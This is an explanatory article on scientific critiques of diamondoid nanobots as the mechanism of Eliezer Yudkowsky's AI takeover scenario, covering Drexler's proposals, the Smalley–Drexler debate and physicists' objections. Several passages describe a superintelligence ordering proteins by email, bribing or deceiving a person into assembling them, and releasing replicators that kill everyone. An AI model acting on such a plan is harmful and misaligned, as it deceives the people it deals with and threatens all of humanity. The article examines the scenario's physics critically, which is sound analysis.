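# Scientific critiques of diamondoid nanobots as an AI takeover mechanism

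## Molecular assemblers and the AI takeover scenario built on them

Diamondoid nanobots are hypothetical self-copying machines, no bigger than bacteria, with working parts made of diamond or an equally stiff material. Nobody has built one, or anything close to one. They come up in the debate about AI because Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could exterminate humanity, used them for years as his example of how this might happen. In that example, an AI far more intelligent than any human designs the machines, gets someone to make the first ones without knowing what they are, and lets them multiply until they can kill everyone at once.

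The nanobots in Yudkowsky's scenario are based on molecular nanotechnology, a proposal by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. He argued in the 1980s that people would one day manufacture things by moving molecules into place mechanically, one reaction at a time. Chemists and physicists have debated the proposal since the 1990s, mostly without considering AI, so their objections apply to the takeover scenario only where it borrows from Drexler, which it does extensively.

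### Proteins as a first step

Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, a four-page paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, began with the limits of making small things by carving them from bulk material, as chip makers do. As the parts shrink, the graininess of atoms spoils them. Living cells instead build upwards from molecules. The ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, reads genetic instructions and strings amino acids into proteins, and its own fifty-odd protein components can assemble themselves in a test tube. Drexler proposed using this machinery by designing new proteins, having bacteria produce them, and letting them assemble into devices that hold and position reactive molecules.

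Drexler argued that designing new proteins is a different problem from predicting how natural ones fold, which chemists in 1981 could not do. Evolution keeps any protein that folds well enough, so natural proteins drift towards the edge of stability, and their shapes are hard to predict. A designer can choose sequences whose folds are more stable than they need to be. With twenty kinds of amino acid, a chain of 1,000 has 20^1000 possible sequences, or roughly 10^1300. Even if only one in 10^700 folds predictably, that leaves 10^600 usable proteins.

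The arithmetic proves less than it seems to, because a vast number of good designs is useful only if someone can find them, and nobody finds a one-in-10^700 object by trial and error. Drexler was counting on charged groups, sulphur cross-links and other known techniques to guide the search. Later developments have supported this part of the argument. Protein design is now a working field, and David Baker won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

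Protein machines need water and moderate warmth, which rules out a lot of chemistry. Drexler therefore proposed using them to build a second generation of machines from compact solids, with strong bonds running in all three dimensions. These could work at reduced pressure or extreme temperatures, using mechanical arms to press highly reactive fragments into place. The paper describes this step in a few sentences and includes no design. Drexler also pointed out that when a system checks its own assembly work, its net error rate is roughly the raw error rate multiplied by the fraction of errors the check misses. If one placement in 10,000 goes wrong and the check misses one error in 10,000, about one placement in 100 million stays wrong.

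Drexler acknowledged that he was arguing by analogy with existing technology, not by proof, but he still put the burden on doubters. He argued that anyone who rejected his conclusion had to believe that protein design would stay out of reach indefinitely, that proteins could not make up complex machines, or that protein machines could not build their successors. Later debate has mostly been about whether anyone could make those successors and whether they would work.

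### Assemblers and replicators

Drexler proposed and named the molecular assembler in *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book for general readers. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, the two theorists who did most to carry Drexler's programme forward, compare it to an industrial robot in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). The assembler holds reactive molecular fragments and so controls exactly when and where each reaction takes place.

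An assembler performs mechanosynthesis, the making or breaking of chosen chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting parts. An ordinary chemist instead mixes ingredients and lets the molecules collide until some meet in the right way. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book on AI extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) compare ordinary chemistry to shaking a bag of LEGO bricks and hoping, the ribosome to joining ready-made LEGO sets, and mechanosynthesis to placing each brick by hand. A computational physicist who writes as titotal (2023) points out in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* that a tool at this scale cannot simply grip a part and let go of it. The tool has to bond to the part, bond the part to the workpiece, and then break its own bond with the part.

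An assembler that can build almost anything can presumably build another assembler. A machine that copies itself from the materials and energy around it is called a replicator. Drexler calculated how fast replicators would multiply if each copy took 1,000 seconds. Ten hours contain 36 such periods, so one replicator would become 2^36, or about 69 billion. If the raw material never ran out, the copies would outweigh the Earth within two days.

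Raw material does run out, and Drexler made this calculation in a chapter explaining how manufactured goods could become cheap. In a later chapter, "Engines of Destruction", he warned that tough artificial "bacteria" able to feed on almost anything could outcompete real bacteria, spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. The danger became famous as "grey goo", although by 2003 Drexler was arguing that molecular manufacturing did not need free-roaming replicators.

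### Stiff machines in a vacuum

*Engines of Creation* contains little engineering. Drexler (1991) supplied it in his MIT thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, which assembled methods for modelling moving parts a few nanometres across. The thesis grew into the 1992 textbook *Nanosystems*, where gears, bearings and rods of diamond-like material working in a vacuum largely replace the protein machines of 1981.

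Breaking a single bond between two carbon atoms takes about 3.6 electronvolts (eV), some 140 times the thermal energy that jostles every molecule at room temperature, which is about 0.026 eV. The chance that a random jolt carries an energy E falls off as e^(−E/kT), where kT is that thermal energy. For a carbon–carbon bond, the chance is around 10^−60, so even at ten trillion vibrations a second, the bond would last far longer than the age of the universe before a jolt broke it.

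Proteins have strong bonds along their backbones, but much weaker forces hold the chain in its folded shape. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that these forces are at least ten times weaker than a carbon–carbon bond, and perhaps hundreds or thousands of times weaker. A contact with a hundredth of that bond's strength has an energy of 0.036 eV, barely more than the thermal energy. A protein keeps its shape because many such contacts act together, but it flexes constantly.

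Flexing matters because an assembler has to bring its tool to the right atom. Heat makes any springy support vibrate by a typical distance of √(kT/s), where s is its stiffness. At room temperature, this is about 0.02 nanometres for a support with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre. A support a hundred times softer moves by about 0.2 nanometres, more than the length of a carbon–carbon bond, so the tool may well react with the wrong atom. The vacuum also helps prevent unwanted reactions, since a fragment reactive enough to bond to diamond on contact will usually bond as readily to a stray molecule of water or oxygen.

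The strong bonds that keep heat from pulling the parts apart also make the parts hard for a tool to alter. Each step in building them involves energies on the scale of electronvolts, applied in the right place.

*Nanosystems* describes a planetary gear of about 3,500 atoms and a computer that calculates by sliding diamond rods past one another. Drexler chose rods because they were the easiest design to analyse in 1992, though he could imagine better computers. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore treat the book's figures as conservative, including its estimate that a manufacturing system could copy itself in about an hour. But a calculation that a gear would turn without falling apart doesn't show how to make the gear. Yudkowsky and Soares concede something similar about a medical device that Freitas designed on Drexler's principles, remarking that a one-kilogram sphere of flawless diamond is easier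 to describe on paper than to synthesise.

The word "diamondoid" has two meanings. Most chemists use it for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons, the smallest of which, adamantane, has ten carbon atoms. Supporters of molecular nanotechnology use it for any stiff, strongly bonded solid comparable to diamond. Their examples, titotal notes, include carbon nanotubes, silicon carbide and even sapphire, which contains no carbon. The takeover scenario uses the word in this wider sense, so the existence of adamantane, which chemists handle every day, is not evidence that the scenario's machines could be built.

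Laboratories already had an instrument that could move single atoms, the scanning probe microscope. It moves an extremely fine tip across a surface and builds up an image point by point. The scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) measures a tiny electric current that leaks across the gap between tip and surface, while the atomic force microscope (AFM) measures the force between them. In 1990 IBM researchers reported using an STM to spell out their company's name with 35 xenon atoms. However, xenon atoms sit loosely on cold metal, and sliding them around forms no strong bonds. Whether a tip could position carbon atoms on diamond, which does require forming strong bonds, was a much harder question.

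### From nanowar to "diamondoid bacteria"

Yudkowsky took an early interest in molecular nanotechnology and at first saw AI as the remedy for its dangers. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, quotes an essay, last revised around 1999, in which Yudkowsky reported that Drexler's ballpark date for nanotechnology was 2013 but guessed "no later than 2010", because machines could already write any DNA sequence and microscope tips had recently begun to form individual bonds. *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (den Otter, 1999), a reply on a futurist mailing list, quotes a message from March 1999 in which Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving, with "nanowar" likely before 2015 and possible from 2003. Yudkowsky's solution was to build a superhuman AI first. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out the technologies, effort and resources needed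 to reach the Singularity, meaning the arrival of intelligence greater than human, and proposed founding an institution to bring it about.

The nanotechnology forecast was wrong. Garfinkel treats it as a sign of overconfidence, but admits to picking unflattering examples and notes that Yudkowsky was only about twenty. Yudkowsky has asked readers to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. The failed date is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because the forecast concerned human engineers. Another remark in the essay is a better guide to Yudkowsky's later thinking. Yudkowsky wrote that, given a time machine, 100 kilobytes or so of information from the future could specify a protein that would build a device that would deliver nanotechnology overnight. The later takeover scenario is nearly the same, with a superintelligence in place of the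 time machine.

By about 2013 Yudkowsky was describing that route in stages. The AI solves the problem of predicting protein structures and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. When mixed, these proteins form something like an artificial ribosome that follows instructions sent as sound. This builds a second stage of nanotechnology, which builds a third, which builds diamondoid machinery. The path is the one Drexler proposed in 1981, except that an AI does the engineering much faster. *For FAI*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong by a sympathetic writer with a background in materials science, warned that brushing physics aside in this way made AI risk look like science fiction.

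The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" came later still. titotal traced its first online appearance to a Twitter post by Yudkowsky on 15 September 2021, and in 2023 found no use of it in Google Scholar. It is neither an established nanotechnology term nor a kind of microbe, though the wording suggests one or the other. The closest precedent is the artificial "bacteria" of *Engines of Creation*. Yudkowsky has since changed the wording.

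Most critics have in mind the version in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", an essay published in June 2022 (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's). In its scenario, an AI gains access to the internet and emails DNA sequences to a firm that ships back proteins. The AI bribes or persuades a person who doesn't know who the client is to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they form a first-stage nanofactory. The nanofactory builds the machinery that produces diamondoid bacteria, which run on sunlight and build themselves from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. The bacteria may join into tiny rockets or jets to ride the jet stream around the world. They hide in people's bloodstreams and strike on a timer, so that everyone dies within the same second.

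Yudkowsky also took a jab at earlier critics who had doubted that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and who had gone quiet after AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that predicts protein structures. The jab is fair with respect to folding, but inventing a set of proteins that assemble themselves into a factory is harder than predicting how a given chain folds, and inventing a factory that works in diamond is harder still.

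The essay presents this scenario as a "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence would do at least as well as a plan that human engineers had already analysed, and would probably do something better. In an earlier interview, which Horgan (2016) published as *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky spoke of children "killed by nanomachines in their sleep" but at once added "Vivid detail warning!" and admitted to not knowing whether nanomachines would be involved at all. The scenario is therefore an illustration, not a forecast. But if even a superintelligence could not build Drexler's machines by this route, the scenario does not establish a lower bound on what an AI could do, though the AI might still win in some other way.

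### Five claims

The plan as written works only if five claims are all true. The broader thesis that a superintelligent AI could overpower humanity does not depend on any of them. It helps to consider the claims separately because a critic may accept some and reject others.

1. The machine is physically possible. Stiff parts a few nanometres across, made of a diamond-like solid, can slide, turn and carry out chemistry without seizing up or fusing together. The support for this is the body of calculation in *Nanosystems* and the work that followed it. Living cells show that self-copying molecular machines can exist, but cells are soft and full of water, so they say little about dry ones made of diamond.

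2. There is a path to it from proteins. Yudkowsky and Soares point to bone and wood, which organisms make with the help of proteins although neither is simply protein. Both form in the wet, at body or garden temperature, and neither involves setting reactive carbon in place on a diamond surface. Somewhere between the beaker and the finished machine the work has to pass from water into something like a vacuum.

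3. An AI could design it with few experiments. The scenario has room for a handful of mail-order deliveries and none for decades of laboratory work. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the design as mostly a problem that thinking can solve and do not expect the testing to take very long. They offer this as their best guess.

4. It can replicate outdoors. A factory can supply its machines with purified ingredients and keep the air out. A free-living replicator must extract carbon from air that is about 0.04% carbon dioxide, power itself by sunlight, and keep water and oxygen away from its tools while it does so. Algae manage the first two, and can double their numbers in less than a day. A calculation by Freitas, which Yudkowsky and Soares cite, has artificial replicators on the same diet blacking out the sky in under three days.

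5. It beats living cells. A replicator no better than a bacterium would enter a world already full of bacteria, and of immune systems that deal with them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect machines that are to cells what aeroplanes are to birds, on the grounds that evolution can only move by small steps and that protein is a weak material. Drexler had made much the same case in 1981, observing that bone is no match for graphite composite and that nerves carry signals more slowly than wires. Aeroplanes, composites and wires all come out of factories, however, and a free-living replicator has to carry its factory with it.

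## Smalley against Drexler, 2001–2003

Chemists doubted Drexler's machines for years before Smalley argued the case in public. Simson Garfinkel's *Critique of Nanotechnology* (1990) reported some of their doubts. (This Garfinkel is a science writer with a chemistry degree, not the one who assessed Yudkowsky's forecasts.) Robert Silbey, a chemistry professor at MIT, told Garfinkel that Drexler treated molecules as rigid parts, although they vibrate and bend even when cross-links tie their carbon atoms into a network. Rick Danheiser, another MIT chemist, said that some of the ring-shaped structures in Drexler's design for a mechanical computer could not exist. Garfinkel added that a robot arm could probably pick up a single atom, since lone atoms stick to whatever they touch, but that releasing it might take more energy than the machine had.

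Drexler replied in the same issue. He had calculated the vibrations and thought his machines could tolerate them. The suspect rings resembled cyclobutadiene, a ring of four carbon atoms that starts reacting at 25 degrees above absolute zero. Drexler pointed out that cyclobutadiene reacts with other cyclobutadiene molecules, and that a machine holding each ring in its own slot would keep the rings apart. He telephoned Danheiser and reported that Danheiser agreed. Drexler did not expect assemblers to handle single atoms, though he admitted to having "sometimes used language that may suggest literal atom-by-atom construction". He meant that an assembler would position reactive pieces of molecules to within a tenth of a nanometre.

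Garfinkel also noticed that such arguments rarely end, because nobody can prove that no arrangement of atoms will work. If a critic showed that one of Drexler's structures would not work, Drexler could always propose another. A critic who wanted to rule out assemblers altogether needed an objection that applied to every possible design.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University in Houston, argued that Drexler's robots would "never" arrive in his article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in the September 2001 issue of *Scientific American*. Smalley had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of pure carbon, and had campaigned for years for a national nanotechnology programme in the United States. *Engines of Creation* had drawn him into the field in 1991.

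Smalley argued that an assembler inserting one atom into a molecule would disturb the others, because the electrons that hold a molecule together respond to every atom nearby. In a 1997 newspaper interview, Pescovitz's *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, he said that some 10 or 20 atoms take part in a typical reaction. Each can move in three directions, which gives up to 60 independent motions, or degrees of freedom. Smalley believed that an assembler would have to control them all.

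Smalley argued that to control a reaction, a nanobot would need a manipulator for every atom involved. The reaction happens in a space about a nanometre across, which is too small to hold all the manipulators because they are made of atoms themselves. He called this the fat-fingers problem. He also described a sticky-fingers problem, in which the manipulator's atoms bond to the atom they are carrying, often making it impossible to release that atom in the right place. He wrote that both problems were fundamental and unavoidable.

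Drexler, Freitas, Merkle and five colleagues published a rebuttal later that year. They pointed out that many reactions need only two reactants to meet, so a surface can hold one still while a single tool brings up the other. They also cited the ribosome, which has neither problem. In an open letter in April 2003, Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a straw man and insisted that he had always proposed positioning reactive molecules, never individual atoms. His 1981 paper supports this, in a passage reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that describes manipulators wielding tools and moving "molecular objects". Smalley's account of fingers placing single atoms matches some of the looser popular descriptions of an assembler, including a few of Drexler's own, but not the technical proposal.

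*Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed the open letter in December 2003, with a reply from Smalley, a second letter from Drexler and a closing letter from Smalley. Baum (2003) introduced the exchange in *Nanotechnology*. Smalley welcomed Drexler's agreement that fingers could not place single atoms, and extended the argument to molecules. He reasoned that a reactive molecule contains several atoms, so placing the molecule would take even more fingers. Drexler answered that the atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours and need nothing else to keep them in place.

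In the closing letter, Smalley restated his argument without the finger metaphor. He wrote that pushing two molecules together moves them in only a few directions, whereas a reaction follows a path through a space of many dimensions. A rigid tool can move in three directions and turn about three axes, so it controls six motions, compared with about 60 in Smalley's example.

The physicist Richard Jones doubted that Drexler's machines were a good route to nanotechnology, but he also rejected this argument of Smalley's. In *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?*, a post on his blog Soft Machines (MNT is molecular nanotechnology), he concluded that it would make ordinary chemistry impossible too, since a chemist who heats two substances in a flask doesn't control 60 motions either.

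Jones used an energy landscape to explain why molecules in a flask can react without outside control. Each location represents a possible arrangement of the atoms, and its height represents the energy of that arrangement. The starting molecules lie in one deep hollow and the products in another, connected by a valley that leads over a mountain pass. The atoms could in principle go anywhere, but they almost never climb the surrounding peaks because doing so takes so much energy. Fixing one molecule to a surface and holding the other removes some of the possible motions, which should make the route simpler.

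Jones also cited an experiment by Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues, who used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to prepare two molecules of iodobenzene, bring the pieces together and join them into biphenyl, a molecule of two linked carbon rings. Jones suspected that Smalley's argument would have ruled this reaction out. He cautioned that the team worked at 20 degrees above absolute zero, presumably to stop the molecules wandering off, and that pushing alone was not enough. The tip also had to inject and withdraw electrons to change the molecules' chemical state. The experiment therefore shows that a single tip can guide a reaction, but the reaction was not purely mechanical and did not involve diamond.

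Philip Moriarty, a scanning-probe physicist at the University of Nottingham who is also sceptical of Drexler's larger claims, agreed with Jones about Smalley. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes him as saying that Smalley "misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis", though Moriarty thought some of Smalley's other criticisms were important. Two sceptics of Drexler's claims rejected the fat-fingers argument because of its physics, so it is a poor reason to think that assemblers are impossible.

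The sticky fingers objection is harder to dismiss, because a tool on this scale does bond to whatever it carries. The 2001 rebuttal accepted that some reactions would fail for this reason but denied that all of them would. The tool can release a fragment only if the fragment is bonded more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool when the tool pulls away.

Walch and Merkle had calculated one way to do this in 1998, and the magazine printed a drawing of such a reaction with Drexler's letter. The tool carries a carbene, a carbon atom with two electrons free to form new bonds. It moves towards a pair of bonded carbon atoms on a diamond surface, and the carbene bonds to them without crossing an energy barrier. A double bond still connects the new atom to the tool. Twisting the tool through 90 degrees breaks one half of that double bond, pulling breaks the other half, and the carbon atom stays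 on the surface.

*Is the Revolution Real?*, a defence of Drexler published by the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, quotes Merkle contrasting this calculation with Smalley's metaphors about boys and girls in love. The calculation does answer the claim that letting go is impossible in principle, but it covers only one reaction at one kind of site. Experiments were needed to show whether a real tool could find the right pair of atoms, and then do the same next to the atom it had just put down.

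### Water or vacuum

Smalley's second argument was better. Drexler had compared assemblers to enzymes and ribosomes, and Smalley took the comparison literally. An enzyme is usually a protein, folded so that certain molecules fit into a pocket where its atoms help them react in a particular way. Smalley did not doubt that an enzyme could do precise chemistry. In the 1997 interview he had said that with a catalyst or enzyme at the end of an assembler's finger, "I think you can do it". In 2003 he asked what would have to surround such a tool for it to work.

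Smalley argued that an assembler working in water could not make anything chemically unstable in water. He remarked that biology, for all its variety, can't produce steel, copper, aluminium, titanium or a crystal of silicon, and so can't make a radio or a laser. If the assembler worked in a vacuum, Drexler needed enzyme-like precision without water's help. Water holds an enzyme in shape by pushing its oily parts together, surrounding its charged parts and forming weak bonds with others. Smalley wrote that a chemistry able to do without water "has eluded us for centuries", and asked Drexler to describe one. The philosopher Otávio Bueno calls this choice between water and a vacuum "Smalley's dilemma" in *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology* (2004).

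Smalley wrote that enzymes can only work in water, but he was wrong to treat it as a requirement for every enzyme-like tool. Zaks and Klibanov had shown in 1984 that many enzymes also function in organic solvents with no water present, and the Foresight Institute added that a few, including alcohol dehydrogenase, can act on vapours with no liquid at all. This correction helps Drexler less than Foresight supposed, because Foresight gave no example of an enzyme that makes diamond, silicon or metal, with or without water.

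Drexler's second letter follows much the same plan as the 1981 paper, in which wet molecular machines build better ones, so the limits of water would apply only to the early stages. Neither man described how a machine that works in liquid would make parts for one that works without it. The takeover scenario doesn't explain this step either, and the enzyme argument reappeared in 2023 as an objection to the scenario.

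Smalley also exaggerated the novelty of dry chemistry. Drexler pointed out that chemists already made metals, semiconductors and diamond by chemical vapour deposition, in which a gas reacts on a surface and leaves a solid layer. They could not choose where each piece of the layer went. Drexler proposed to control this placement through mechanosynthesis, which he also called machine-phase chemistry.

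Drexler expected three benefits from mechanical control. It would prevent most side reactions, because molecules that never meet can't react. It would speed up the intended reaction, because molecules held in the best orientation would collide more than a trillion times a second. And other groups of atoms, fixed beside the reaction site, could do much of what a solvent or catalyst does. Drexler wrote that with "suitably chosen reactants", each step could take about a millionth of a second and be as reliable as a switching operation in a computer. He referred Smalley to *Nanosystems* for the supporting analysis.

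The speed is plausible if the reactants are suitable, since a trillion collisions a second allow a million attempts in a microsecond. Reliability is harder to achieve. In a simplified model, the intended reaction competes with one unwanted reaction whose energy barrier is higher by D. The unwanted reaction occurs with a probability of roughly e^(−D/kT), where kT is the thermal energy, about 0.026 eV at room temperature. If a machine of a billion atoms takes one step per atom and is to contain one mistake on average, D has to be about 0.54 eV, or 15% of the energy of a carbon–carbon bond. If D is 0.3 eV, about one step in 100,000 goes wrong, and the machine contains some 10,000 mistakes.

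A difference of half an electronvolt is ordinary in chemistry, so Drexler's figure is not absurd. But the designer has to find such a difference at every step, including awkward ones at edges and corners and on half-finished surfaces. The calculation gives the size of the difference needed but does not show that it exists at each step. Drexler assumes that it does when he writes of "suitably chosen reactants", but Smalley had asked him to demonstrate it.

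Bueno complains that Drexler answered neither side of the dilemma and retreated from chemistry into mechanics. This is a little unfair, since Drexler did explain what would replace the solvent and why he expected fewer side reactions. Much of his letter, though, is about computers, conveyors and redundancy. These were reasonable replies to some of Smalley's other questions, such as how a nanobot would detect an error or replace a damaged tool, but they don't help with a reaction that gives the wrong product.

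### A very short list

By the closing letter, Smalley accepted that a robot arm pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but he expected it to be the wrong one most of the time. Drexler had written that in such cases a designer must change the conditions or choose a different product. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of conditions and products would work reliably.

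This objection applies to the machines Drexler actually proposed and doesn't depend on the arguments about fingers or water. When he advised choosing another target, Drexler conceded that some targets may be out of reach, so the disagreement was about how many were.

A short list of reactions would rule out the assembler of *Engines of Creation*, which was supposed to make almost anything. But a machine made entirely of carbon and hydrogen in a diamond-like arrangement might need only a few kinds of reaction, such as removing a hydrogen atom, adding carbon and capping the surface again, repeated many times. In 1990, Garfinkel had doubted that an arm could bond to any arbitrary piece of a molecule. Drexler made a similar argument in reply, saying that a limited range of tools would be enough because a long series of simple operations can add up to a complicated object.

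Moriarty's view falls between the two. He thought that Drexler had chosen the materials in *Nanosystems* carefully and cleverly, with surface chemistry in mind, but could not see why anyone would extend the method to practically every element. The narrower claim about those materials might nearly be enough for the takeover scenario, since building one kind of machine does not require a universal assembler. But a machine that runs on air and sunlight must split carbon dioxide and capture light as well as add carbon to diamond, and both tasks require further reactions.

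The few reactions on the list would also have to work very reliably. Drexler estimated in 1990 that an assembler arm would contain about a million atoms. If each atom took one operation and one operation in a thousand failed, arms would have an average of about 1,000 defects. If one in a million failed, the average would fall to one, and about 37% of arms would have none. Some defects do no harm, and Drexler's plans included spare parts and other protection against failures. Even so, a 90% success rate, which is good for a microscope experiment, would be far too low for manufacturing.

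The letters could not settle these questions because each reaction has its own energy barriers, and learning how often it works requires calculating those barriers reliably and then trying the reaction. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated an assembler, but argued that researchers had separately demonstrated its two main functions, mechanosynthesis with atomic-scale positioning and a robot's replication of itself from parts. This argument understated the remaining work. A robot that assembles ready-made parts doesn't have to make them from molecules, and as Moriarty complained in 2005, nobody had yet used a tip to pull even one hydrogen atom off a diamond surface. Researchers did not test how reliably a tool can place carbon until 2026.

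### Fixed factories and roaming replicators

Smalley also attacked assemblers in 2001 because he believed that Drexler's plans required them to copy themselves. He tried to show this with arithmetic that Bueno quotes. An assembler that placed a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to make 30 grams of product, so one assembler would be useless. But if an assembler consisted of a billion atoms, it could copy itself in a second. After a minute there would be 2^60 of them, or about 10^18, and together they could make the same 30 grams in 0.6 milliseconds.

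Drexler and his colleagues objected that *Nanosystems* proposed a million operations a second, a thousandth of Smalley's figure, and that diamondoid machines running at Smalley's speed would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds. They were right about the speed, but the slower figure makes a single assembler even less useful, since its task would take 19 billion years. At that speed, an assembler would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, the figure Drexler had used in *Engines of Creation*, and sixty rounds of doubling would take just under 17 hours. Making things in bulk this way requires an enormous number of molecular tools, and Smalley assumed that each would belong to an independent robot.

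By 2003 Drexler was instead describing a nanofactory, an enclosed factory that would fit on a desktop. Rows of fixed machines would join small parts into larger ones, conveyors would carry the parts between machines, and computers would control the work. A nanofactory could make large products, including another nanofactory, so Drexler had not abandoned replication entirely. But he wrote that nanofactories would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". Bueno notes that Drexler was also working with Chris Phoenix on designs for large-scale production that did not need self-replication.

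The quarrel over roaming replicators was partly about money, which helps explain why the letters are so bitter. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* magazine about the dangers of nanotechnology and other new technologies. Smalley worried that such fears would reduce public support for the field just as the US government was starting to spend heavily on it. Drexler thought Smalley was misleading the public about a real security risk, and called for an independent scientific review.

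According to The New Atlantis, an earlier version of the 2003 law that increased federal spending on nanotechnology called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. After an industry group approached a senator's staff, the final version instead called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. Smalley ended his closing letter, printed the same winter, by describing essays by Houston schoolchildren, many of whom worried about nanobots spreading around the world. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, argue that the magazines also shaped the dispute by recruiting the two men to represent opposite views of what was really a complicated set of uncertainties.

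Drexler's distinction between factories and swarms was a fair answer to Smalley, but it means his defence does not cover the machines in Yudkowsky's scenario, which would have to work without a factory's walls or purified supplies.

Garfinkel had raised part of this problem in 1990, when he asked what would stop small reactive molecules from getting into the machinery and fouling it. Drexler answered that solid walls would keep them out, while binding sites at the intake would select the right raw materials from a solution. That may be enough for a factory supplied with a known mixture of chemicals, but a device outdoors or in someone's bloodstream would have to draw its materials from a far dirtier mixture that no one had purified.

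The Foresight Institute acknowledged that people could use any sufficiently capable manufacturing technology to build dangerous replicators. It thought this unlikely because it would take deliberate effort and people would have little practical reason to do it. An AI that wanted to kill everyone would have a reason, but it would also need a design for a replicator that could survive outside a factory, and Drexler's letters do not contain one.

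## Physicists' objections to diamondoid machines, 2004–2017

Richard Jones, the physicist who rejected Smalley's fat-fingers argument, had his own objections to Drexler's machines. Jones studies polymers and other soft materials, and in his 2004 book *Soft Machines* he argued that nanotechnology should copy living cells instead of shrinking mechanical engineering. In *The future of nanotechnology*, an article in Physics World, he called cell biology Drexler's most compelling argument but doubted it was good evidence for dry cogs made of diamond.

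At the end of 2005, after a debate at Nottingham, Jones published *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* on Soft Machines and described research that might answer each challenge. In the comments under the post, he compared the list to a referee's report on an imaginary $50 million proposal. He would reject it, give the applicants $2 million for preliminary studies, and ask them to come back in two years. Several supporters of molecular nanotechnology replied there, and Freitas and Merkle answered a later article of his in 2008.

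### Surfaces that rearrange

The gears and bearings in Drexler's designs are large, oddly shaped molecules, which their designers drew with modelling software. The software treats a structure as stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is bent or stretched too far. Jones thought this assumption was risky, because many of the parts have strained bonds and all have a large surface area for their volume. In a cube of diamond two nanometres wide, about a quarter of the atoms are on the surface.

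Each carbon atom inside a diamond is bonded to four neighbours. Cutting the diamond leaves atoms on the new face with at least one neighbour missing and a spare electron. These atoms can often lower their energy by shifting position and bonding to something else nearby, which physicists call reconstruction. Jones pointed out that clean surfaces seldom have the structure that simple modelling predicts, and that some small diamond clusters are most stable with a coat of graphite-like carbon. A gear tooth that grew such a coat would change shape and might no longer mesh.

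A part does not have to be in its most stable form to be useful. Diamond is slightly less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but a high energy barrier keeps it from turning into graphite. Jones allowed for this, but wanted to know how high the barriers were for actual machine parts and how much energy a running machine would supply to push atoms over them.

Proponents proposed capping the surface, usually with hydrogen, so that no atom has a spare electron. Freitas and Merkle wrote in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008) that most nanodiamond crystals do not turn to graphite if "properly passivated", meaning capped in this way. A commenter on *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, a LessWrong post about Jones's views, gave the example of adamantane, a ten-carbon cage covered in hydrogen, which melts at 270°C and recrystallises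 without becoming graphite.

Jones replied to Freitas and Merkle in *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity*, a 2009 post on Soft Machines. He cited quantum simulations by Raty and colleagues in which the surfaces of "ideally terminated" diamond particles 1.2 and 1.4 nanometres across rearranged spontaneously at low temperature. In surface science, "ideally terminated" usually describes a crystal cut with its atoms left in their original positions and no hydrogen attached. If the team simulated bare particles of this kind, the result does not contradict Freitas and Merkle, who were discussing hydrogen-capped crystals.

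Capping helps less while a part is being built. A tool must strip the hydrogen from a spot before adding carbon there, so a half-built gear has bare patches. Brian Wang, a technology blogger who argued with Jones at length, pointed to a new paper by Peng, Freitas, Merkle and colleagues. They had used about 10,000 hours of computing time to simulate placing pairs of carbon atoms on diamond, and found that it worked at room temperature. Jones welcomed the paper but said it dealt with one operation on one surface. Nobody had checked whether the finished cogs and rotors, or the many intermediate shapes, were stable. Jones remarked that "none of us are able to do density functional theory in our heads", referring to the standard method for checking, an approximate quantum calculation of a structure's energy.

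Adamantane and the simulated placements are strong evidence that some small diamond structures hold together. They don't show how many of the shapes a machine needs would survive, and someone would have to check that part by part.

### Thermal noise

At room temperature, a machine's atoms vibrate as much in a vacuum as in air, even though a vacuum removes the gas molecules that would hit the machine. A part's typical displacement, √(kT/s), depends on both its stiffness s and the thermal energy kT.

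Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, gives 10 newtons per metre as a typical stiffness for nanometre-scale diamondoid components. Thermal motion displaces such a part by about √(kT/stiffness). At 300 K, about room temperature, kT is 4.14 × 10^−21 joules, so the displacement is 0.02 nanometres, or 13% of the 0.154-nanometre bond between carbon atoms in diamond. If the stiffness is only 1 newton per metre, the displacement is 0.064 nanometres, or 42% of the bond length.

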